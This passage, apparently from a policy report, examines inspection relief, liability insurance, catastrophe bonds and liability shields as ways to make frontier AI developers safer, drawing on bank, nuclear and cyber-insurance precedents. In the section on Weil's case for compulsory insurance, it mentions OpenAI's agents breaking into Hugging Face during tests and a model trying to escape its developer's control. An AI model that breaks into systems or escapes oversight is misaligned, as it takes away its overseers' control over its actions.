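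Crossing the limit shortened the average gap between examinations by 98 days. Rezende and Wu estimated that a gap 100 days shorter raised a bank's return on equity by 1.68 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. The shorter gap also lowered the share of troubled loans by 0.64 points, compared with an average of about 1%. All the banks compared had good ratings, so more frequent examinations appear to have helped even banks whose ratings were good enough to qualify for fewer.

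Those are surprisingly large effects for a difference of about three months, and the study is a working paper. In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, a comment on an early draft, Emmons (2012) objected that the study concerns small community banks and cannot tell us about large ones. However, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each supervisory district with banks of similar size elsewhere, and reports that those which received more supervisory attention had less risky loans, without lower growth or profits.

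Less supervision also seems to make failures more likely. Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) studied a cut in supervision that the banks had not caused. The affected banks made riskier loans, grew faster and failed more often. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent banks. An AI regulator that audited less could likewise have more weaknesses to find and start addressing each one later.

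Inspections can improve safety as well as detect violations. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a 2012 paper in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous industries in California with 409 similar workplaces that the state's safety regulator could have picked but did not. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

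Extra random visits achieved much less in the Gujarat experiment described earlier, so the benefit of an inspection depends on what inspectors find and what they can make a firm do about it. But random visits also show a regulator how well the firms it trusts behave, which it never learns if it inspects only the firms it suspects. A few random audits of developers given lighter treatment would show whether they still deserved it.

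### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably has the most developed system for linking inspection to measured results. Since 2000, nuclear plant operators have sent it performance indicators every quarter, including how often the reactor shut down unexpectedly, how reliable the backup safety systems were and how much cooling water leaked. The commission gives a colour to each indicator and to each problem its inspectors find. A problem's colour often depends on how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

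| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | Added yearly chance of core damage from a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 25 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A plant with only green results gets the basic inspection programme. After a white result, inspectors return to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause. A yellow result or several white ones lead to a broader inspection. For the worst results, a large team examines the whole plant, and the commission can order it to shut down.

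Even plants with good results get the basic programme, which includes inspectors who work at the site every day. The Government Accountability Office's 2006 review of the system found that inspection activities averaged 77 hours a week per plant in 2005, or about 4,000 hours a year. A nuclear operator with excellent scores therefore has far more contact with its regulator than a frontier developer would under a yearly audit.

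Even so, the system missed one of the most serious safety problems in the industry's recent history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when they found a large hole in the steel around it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant.

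The plant's performance indicators had been green because it had not shut down unexpectedly too often and its leakage was well within the limits. The leak that did the damage was slow, and total unexplained leakage stayed far below the one gallon a minute that the plant's licence allowed. The indicators measured how the plant was running, which can stay normal for years while part of it corrodes.

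Boric acid also built up on the reactor head and the building's air coolers, and rust-coloured deposits clogged the radiation monitors' filters, so workers had to replace them unusually often. The commission's inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant. The Government Accountability Office's 2004 review found that the commission considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, and therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions about the plant's condition.

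FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary had also misled the commission. In 2006 it acknowledged that employees had knowingly made false statements about their inspections of the reactor head, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. More inspections might not have overcome this deception, but an inspector who looked at the head would not have had to rely on the company's account.

The hole was discovered because another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles in 2001. The commission then pressed operators across the industry, including those with green indicators, to check theirs. Davis-Besse asked to delay its check, and the commission let it run until February 2002. The commission later classified the corrosion as red, its most serious category, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

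Davis-Besse is a single case, and much of the corrosion happened under an older rating system. The newer system does identify weaker plants. By 2006, more than three quarters of the 103 operating plants had received extra oversight at some point since 2001. Indicators are useful, and the commission still relies on them, but they worked better as a reason for extra inspections than as proof that a plant needed less attention.

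A frontier developer could have the same pattern of results. It might report every incident on time, have no known thefts and pass each attack exercise, while its security staff dismissed hundreds of unexplained alerts a month. A regulator that looked only at the results would consider it a good performer, while an auditor who spent a week with the security team might ask about the alerts.

### Trusting the company that makes the software

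The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a form of relief better suited to products that change often. It normally reviews medical devices, including some software, individually, but software companies may update their products many times a year. In 2017 it started the Pre-Cert pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The FDA planned to assess each company's record and working methods. Companies that did well would be able to release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, and the FDA would monitor how the software performed in use.

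The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it lacked the legal powers to put the approach into practice. It had tested parts of the assessment with a small number of volunteers and products, but precertified companies never got the general relief that had been planned, so the pilot can't show whether patients would have been as safe. It does show that a regulator may need new legislation, including the power to demand data after release, before it can rely on trust in a company instead of reviewing its products.

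### Lighter duties in the European rules

The EU's Code of Practice contains the closest existing equivalent for frontier AI. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must normally have completed the full risk assessment itself. A developer can use this route for one type of risk, such as cyberattacks, without using it for the others. Three main conditions apply:

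1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk. If the whole model qualifies, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. The developer itself decides whether it meets the conditions and explains its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

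The requirement for a fully assessed reference model is a good one. Without it, a developer could compare each model only with the previous one and pass every time, even though ten small increases in risk might add up to a large one. The benchmark condition is weaker because the developer runs the tests, and results can depend heavily on the set-up. The code partly addresses this by calling for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors.

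No developer appears to have announced using this route. Outsiders might not find out if one did, because developers send their reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a qualifying model. The AI Office could publish the number of models that qualify each year without revealing any company's secrets.

The AI Act gives developers a way to avoid its stricter duties entirely. The law presumes that a model above the EU's computing threshold has capabilities that create systemic risk, its term for very large-scale harm. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue in the same notice that its model "exceptionally" does not present such risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the developer hasn't supported its arguments well enough, it rejects them and the duties apply.

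The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. After six months, the developer can ask for a new assessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. There seems to be no public example of a developer escaping the duties by either route.

Neither provision really rewards careful work. A model can qualify because it is weak or closely resembles an older one, even if its developer has poor security, so qualifying is no reason to trust the developer with its next model.

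### When the next model is different

Inspection relief relies on past performance to predict future performance. That is fairly reasonable for a factory or a small bank, which changes slowly, though Davis-Besse shows that a plant can deteriorate unnoticed even when its equipment stays the same. A frontier developer may replace its main product within months. GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games described earlier, with the same set-up, so good results for Sol would have been a poor reason to examine Astra less.

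The risk from smaller updates also accumulates between audits. Suppose a developer makes six significant changes to its models or systems a year, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious weakness that only an outside audit would find. The chance of at least one such weakness is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, after one year and about 46% after two. A developer that makes twelve changes a year reaches 46% in the first year. A fixed interval between audits is therefore most lenient toward developers that change their models or systems most often.

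A regulator could instead let certain events trigger an audit, such as a new model, a large rise in a dangerous-capability score or a move to a new data centre. The FRONTIER Act's six-month minimum for adequacy assessments would still allow their depth to vary.

Some of a developer's practices carry over from one model to the next. The staff who control access to the weights, keep the logs and report incidents may work much the same way after a release. If two full audits find no serious fault in those practices, the regulator could reasonably check them every second year while still requiring full tests of each new model. To avoid OSHA's mistake, the law should end this lighter schedule automatically after a serious incident and restore it only after a new audit. The exception suggested earlier, for incidents that the developer promptly reports and fixes, would apply here too.

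Harrington's formula gives a rough idea of how many random audits the regulator should keep. In the earlier example, the chance of detection had to stay above 24%. If audits find 80% of violations, each trusted developer needs to face at least a 30% chance of being audited each year. If audits find only 40%, that chance needs to be about 60%. The formula therefore supports much lighter auditing only where audits are very good at finding problems, and audits for loss of control are not yet that good.

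Automatic monitoring could replace some visits. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied software that Brazil's central bank uses to supervise banks. After the system prompted supervisory action, banks revealed inconsistencies in their risk reports and lent less to weak borrowers. A regulator of AI developers could receive records of security alerts and of access to model weights, and investigate anything unusual. It would still need visits to check that the records were complete.

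Fewer audits may also save a developer too little to change what it does. If a yearly audit costs $5 million and the regulator drops every second one, the developer saves an average of $2.5 million a year. It would have to keep its good standing for eight years to save the $20 million in the example, and a leading developer would barely notice either sum. Earlier release would be worth far more, but the developer would gain that time by skipping checks on a new model, and its record with older models is least informative about new ones.

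## Insurance discounts and the losses insurers do not price

When a regulator rewards a developer with lighter audits, it learns less about that developer. Lower premiums for liability insurance, which pays the damages a company owes to people it has harmed, avoid this problem. An insurer that gives a discount to a careless developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to keep checking. If premiums fell as developers became safer, developers would earn a reward for results without an official having to grant it.

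### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and must pay all of it. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer gains by buying the safeguard, because its expected annual loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. With full insurance at a fixed premium, buying the safeguard leaves the developer $5 million worse off, because the insurer keeps the $10 million saving. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss.

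An insurer can restore the incentive by charging a premium that depends on the risk. A fair premium equals the expected payout, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The safeguard would lower that premium from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But the insurer has to find out whether the safeguard is in place and how much it reduces the risk.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, requires less knowledge. If the developer pays the first $500 million, halving the risk saves it 1% of that sum, or $5 million, which only just covers the cost of the safeguard. The insurer would then cover only half the loss.

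The insurer can also make the safeguard a condition of cover, check it during the year, and refuse to pay if the developer has removed it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of car insurers that track how their customers drive. In one American study, the drivers who agreed to tracking were already safer than others, and became 30% safer once the insurer was tracking them.

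### Losses above the limit of the policy

Insurers cap their payouts, and the cap determines which risks they care about. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and the developer can halve either the risk of a $1 billion loss or the much smaller risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. The insurer would pay $1 billion in either case, so it saves more on average if the developer halves the risk of the smaller, more likely loss.

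| | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, before and after | 2%, then 1% | 0.1%, then 0.05% |
| Fair premium, before and after | $20 million, then $10 million | $1 million, then $0.5 million |
| Saving on the premium | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Fall in expected harm | $10 million | $50 million |

Halving the risk of catastrophe prevents five times as much expected harm as halving the risk of the smaller loss, but earns a twentieth of the discount. If each safeguard cost $5 million, the developer would have a financial reason to buy only the one against the smaller loss. The policy's limit would have to be above $10 billion for the discount to cover the safeguard against catastrophe.

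The developer also has its own assets at stake. If it could pay another $40 billion in damages after the insurance ran out, halving the risk of catastrophe would save it an expected $20 million, far more than the discount. This assumes that a court would hold it liable for the whole loss and that its assets would keep their value after a catastrophe. The second assumption is doubtful for a company whose main asset is its AI business. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $59 billion, and neither the developer nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent that loss.

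### Trout's test

Trout asks two questions about any industry. The first is whether companies already have too little reason to take care, since insurance can improve incentives only when they are faulty. The second is whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

Trout finds several faulty incentives in frontier AI. Developers are judgment-proof against the largest losses, meaning they could not pay the damages. They are also racing for market share. A developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals, and one company's accident could turn the public against them all, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. Trout also suspects that the developer willing to move fastest is often the one that most underestimates the danger.

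These problems are worst for accidents that harm outsiders. Customers harmed by a bad product can stop buying it, so the market already gives developers some reason to protect them. People whose power supply fails because of someone else's AI model can't put that pressure on the developer.

Whether insurers would respond may depend on the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers that enter a new market with small policies often make little effort to study the risk and instead learn what it costs from claims. They cannot afford to learn about catastrophic risks that way.

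Specialist insurers tend to do better. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. Mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record because their owners benefit directly from fewer losses. The evidence from pollution fits this account. Trout cites studies in which insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased it.

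Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophic risks. The policy limit would be about $2 billion or more, and insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would provide no outside check.

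Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell this much cover. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would offer hundreds of millions of dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, but that supply would run out well before $2 billion. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool with higher premiums if the developers do not.

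Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI risks and would probably gain if the market for that insurance grew. He says he completed the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

Even with a $2 billion limit, halving the risk of the $100 billion catastrophe would save only $1 million on a fair premium. Trout's argument is stronger for the conditions an insurer would impose than for the discount. A specialist insurer with a handful of clients could go bankrupt after a single claim, and regulators can take over an insurer that runs short of capital. A specialist insurer might therefore insist on a safeguard to protect itself, even if the expected saving was small.

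Each member of a mutual of five developers would want the others to be careful, because it would help pay for their accidents. But all five might prefer cheap standards to expensive ones, and no outsider would have a vote unless the law provided one. Where victims have to prove negligence, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could save money by keeping normal safety practice lax. Trout prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was at fault.

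There is some evidence that insurers can judge the risk of rare disasters. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report had said one in 20,000. However, insurers failed to foresee the scale of losses from terrorism in 2001 or from business closures in the pandemic. They seem to price a danger reasonably well once they know it exists, but that is less reassuring for AI, which gains new abilities every few months.

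### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make insurance the main form of oversight. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he prefers insurers to verifiers that developers choose and pay, because an insurer has to pay for the damage if it approves a dangerous developer, and loses the customer to a competitor if it exaggerates the danger.

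Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which now certifies the safety of billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building, and they wanted honest tests of electrical equipment.

Government would have less to judge under this scheme. It would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, much as it already does for car insurance. The insurers would hire the AI experts. Each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights. Insurers would charge more if they could not tell how dangerous a model was, so a developer could reduce its premium by giving them better access.

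Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect tail risks, which are very unlikely but extremely large losses. An insurer that could not pay for a catastrophe is judgment-proof too, so for that risk it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out. The government would therefore still need experts for the most serious risks, which reduces the advantage he claims for his scheme.

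He answers that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of loss. Stronger containment during tests might have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and would also help against a model trying to escape its developer's control. This is a good argument for containment, monitoring and the protection of model weights, but a weaker one for safeguards with a single purpose. A filter that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon prevents few ordinary insurance claims, so an insurer would have little reason to offer a discount for it.

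### What happened in cyber insurance

Governments have already tried relying on insurers to improve security. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. It expected insurers to use claims to learn which defences worked, require those defences and charge well-protected companies less. Insurers renewed policies every year, so they could also adapt faster than a legislature.

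The cyber insurance market grew, but security did not improve as expected, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers lacked data because most companies did not have to report attacks other than breaches of personal information. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Premiums then doubled or tripled for many customers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

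Insurers learned less from their own claims than the government had hoped. After an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes did not want anyone to record which defences had been in place, because the victim's customers could use that record in court. This protected the victim from damages but made later attacks harder to prevent.

Verification was also weak. Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company required a second proof of identity at login. A company could honestly answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn the feature on for some old accounts. Insurers that wanted to inspect more closely risked losing customers to competitors that asked for less, and brokers pressed them to keep the process simple.

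As a result, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI systems are harder to inspect and there is less agreement about which safeguards work. They want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports directly rather than wait for insurers to collect the information.

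Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on several defences that they require of every customer. He also argues that crude premiums have some value, since a premium based on a company's size still rises as the company does more of a risky activity. Such a premium could slow a developer's expansion, but it would not reward a careful developer over a careless one of the same size.

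Frontier developers would also pay premiums large enough to justify inspections. No insurer would spend $500,000 inspecting a business that pays a premium of $50,000. But if a developer bought $300 million of cover at 10% of the limit, the same inspection would cost less than 2% of its $30 million premium. Cost is therefore a weaker excuse for relying on questionnaires in frontier AI than it was in cyber insurance. Insurers could still be under just as much pressure to stay lenient, because losing one frontier developer might mean losing a fifth of their business.

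### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 trying to avoid insuring AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* covers the market up to about August. It recommends licensing independent verification organisations, and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes them, sponsored the research.

Most older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. More than 60 American insurers have applied to add AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG sought permission to add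 them but said it had no current plans to do so.

A small market for dedicated AI insurance has also appeared. These are some of the products that CSIS describes.

| Provider | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on the measure in advance |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
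| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million, and the customer must hold a safety certificate |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |

These products mainly serve businesses that use AI. Frontier developers need much more cover. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, which would not satisfy Trout's mandate.

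CSIS documents no case of an insurer giving a frontier developer a lower premium for good evaluation results. The closest arrangement is AIUC's certificate, which requires outside tests every quarter. Customers need the certificate to get insurance, so it is a condition of coverage rather than a discount that grows with safety. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage lower premiums for certified systems, which implies that such discounts are not yet common.

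Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* points out that existing ratings of AI governance show whether a system meets a regulatory standard, but not how likely a loss is or what it would cost, which insurers need to know to set premiums. Insurers may also lack access to the models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June that insurers could not evaluate models such as Anthropic's Mythos because their release was restricted. Even full access would not solve the problems with evaluation scores described earlier.

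The discount would also be modest. At a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If excellent results earned a 20% reduction, the developer would save $3.6 million to $6 million a year, which might pay for a few more security staff.

Sharkey and Abraham expect the shortage of cover to pass. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to one worth $16.5 billion in the United States. They may well be right about the market's size, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it became profitable without giving most customers much reason to improve their security.

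### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers cannot pay for the largest losses, investors might pay for some of them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the entity would pay for the damage with the investors' money, and they would lose it.

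Because the money is already set aside, victims would not depend on an insurer surviving the disaster. The proposal would also reward safety. An independent index would rate each developer's practices, and developers with better ratings would pay investors less.

The price would be high because nobody knows the true risk. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors, for a total of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

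These bonds would raise the limit on cover, but even $5 billion is only 5% of a $100 billion catastrophe. The discount would also be limited. If a good rating cut a developer's annual premium from 14% to 10% of $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year. The rating would depend on the same evaluations that insurers find hard to use.

Someone also has to define which disasters trigger payment. The entity could pay only after a court awarded damages, but victims might wait years for the money. It could pay as soon as a measurable event occurred, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but such an event might do no harm. Payment could instead depend on total AI losses across the industry. This would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

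### A public backstop

For still larger losses, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered system modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Under that act, each nuclear operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond both. In July 2026, a coalition that included AIUC, large insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

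Suppose the pool pays $20 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe and the government pays the rest. The table shows how much each would save, on average, if a developer cut the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.05%.

| Layer | Share of the loss | Fall in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.25 million a year |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | $10 million a year |
| Government | $79.5 billion | $39.75 million a year |

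The pool gives developers a reason to watch one another. If five of them shared it equally, one developer's safeguard would save the other four $8 million a year between them, so they might press that developer to adopt it. But the developer would save only $2 million a year through the pool, so it might still refuse to spend $5 million on the safeguard unless the pool charged riskier members more.

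The government's layer would compensate victims, but if it were free, it would do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. It could even encourage risk-taking, as the coalition says of the federal terrorism insurance programme. In principle, the government could charge each developer a fair premium for its layer. Halving the risk would then save the developers' side the full $50 million, the same as the fall in expected harm. But the government would have to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, and by the rule of three, doing so from experience would take thousands of model-years without a catastrophe. A fee based on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would reward smaller training runs rather than better safeguards.

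The law would also have to specify which events release public money. Nuclear accidents happen at known sites, whereas a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and they did not settle until January 2024.

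Weil suggests letting courts award punitive damages after a near miss, as another way to make developers pay for tail risk. If an incident caused little harm but had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe, a court could order the developer to pay $1 billion, which a large company could afford. The court would have to estimate that 1%, but it would at least have a real incident to examine. But such awards would give developers another strong reason to hide incidents.

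## Legal protection for certified developers, and who pays the certifier

The threat of damages makes a developer careful only if victims can sue and win. A safe harbour weakens that threat for developers that meet a stated standard. California and Connecticut considered safe harbours for AI, but in 2026 both passed laws without one.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under the bill, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A developer sued over an injury or property damage caused by its AI model would have had an affirmative defence if one of these organisations had certified the model at the time. The developer would have had to prove the certification, but would then have won even if the victim could show that the developer had been careless. The only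 exception was intentional misconduct.

Suppose a certified model disrupted a hospital's equipment because its developer had skipped a test that the certifier didn't require. Under the 2025 text, injured patients would have had no claim against the developer.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, objected that immunity removes a company's reason to take care and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also found the controls on certifiers weak, because the bill set no threshold for their independence from the AI industry, let each applicant audit its own independence, and barred the attorney general from changing an applicant's plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, including itself. Fathom describes itself as a non-profit that takes no money from frontier developers,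 so any conflict of interest would concern its influence more than its profits.

The committee passed the bill 10–0, but a version dated 1 May replaced the defence with a weaker protection. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled later that month.

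When the bill returned in January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed any protection in court among its provisions. The objections to immunity probably explain the change. The opponents still included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, two groups that usually disagree about lawsuits. Lawyers for injured people had reason to oppose that protection, but removing it gave companies less reason to support the bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

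As of June, the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a higher one for models that went well beyond it. The bill would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final text dropped the commission, both sets of standards and the link to AB 1405.

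The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Newsom signed it on 9 September. Weil had written in late July that the bill had failed, so Weil's criticism of the shield applies to the 2025 text and not to the law.

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements for IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the developer's having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can decide how much weight to give it. An audit could also help the victim, for example if it recommended a repair that the developer never made. However, the clause mentions only that an audit took place, so lawyers will probably argue about how much of its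 contents a jury should hear.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed its pilot twice in 2026. The first version was in SB 5, which the governor signed on 11 May as Public Act 26-15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)*. An earlier draft of SB 5 had contained a "safe harbor program", but a Senate amendment removed it and added the pilot, according to OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as HB 5222, then repealed that pilot and created a very similar one. The current pilot starts on 1 October 2027, ends on 31 March 2031 and allows up to five IVOs.

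For each risk it intends to check, an IVO applicant must propose an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer that passes can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the state approved the IVO to assess that kind of harm. The evidence is inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

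| Text | What a certificate or audit does for a developer in an injury suit |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Makes the court presume reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise |
| SB 813, as signed | Counts as relevant, with no fixed weight |
| Connecticut's pilot | Counts as evidence for the kinds of harm the IVO assessed |

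A Connecticut developer loses even this help if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a repair that the IVO required. The last condition is good because it gives the developer a financial reason to fix what the IVO finds. It also lets the state keep the reward small, since the developer can lose it by ignoring a single repair.

The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. For verification to matter in a court case by then, the department has to approve IVOs, the IVOs have to verify models, and someone has to suffer harm, sue and reach trial. The evaluators may well have no such case to study.

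### What a shield does to the incentive

Liability gives a developer a reason to reduce harm by any method that costs less than the damages it prevents. Weil argues that a liability shield narrows this incentive, because the developer then gains only from the work that earns the shield.

Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of harm a year. A certifier requires $10 million of work that would cut the harm by 20%. Another safeguard, which the certifier has not thought of, would cost $5 million and cut it by 30%. Without a liability shield, the developer has to pay for all the harm, so both are worth buying, and the harm falls to $56 million (0.8 × 0.7 × 100). With a complete shield, the developer does the certified work and then owes nothing. The second safeguard would save it no money, so the harm stays at $80 million and the victims bear all of it.

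Weaker protection discourages safety spending much less. If certification reduced the damages the developer pays by a quarter, the second safeguard would cost $5 million and still save it $18 million, so it would buy both safeguards. Certification would then lower its damages by $14 million a year, which might be enough to persuade it to volunteer.

Supporters of a shield reply that developers will volunteer for certification only if they gain legal certainty. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the 2025 bill for offering a predictable framework through voluntary cooperation. An AI developer doesn't know what a jury will consider reasonable care, and a certificate would settle that in advance. Fathom makes a similar case for Connecticut's milder version, calling the help in court a "meaningful market incentive".

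The reply is strongest where lawsuits do little to deter developers. Suppose victims recover only 15% of their losses, perhaps because they can rarely prove that a model caused them. The developer then expects to pay $15 million. Neither safeguard would save it enough to justify the expense, since the certified work would save only $3 million and the other safeguard $4.5 million. But the developer would spend $10 million on the certified work to get a shield worth $15 million, and the harm would fall by a fifth.

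That works only if the share of losses that victims recover falls within a narrow range. If they recovered 5%, the shield would be worth $5 million and no developer would pay $10 million for it. If they recovered 20%, the developer would have bought the better safeguard without a shield, so offering one would make the public less safe. A legislature that knew the share recovered in its courts could set the protection accordingly, but there have been too few AI injury cases to estimate it.

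Catastrophes make a complete shield harder to justify. If a certified model caused $100 billion of damage and its developer had $40 billion, the 2025 defence would have kept the victims from recovering that $40 billion. A legislature could limit the protection to smaller claims, or to lawsuits over customers' misuse, as Ball proposes.

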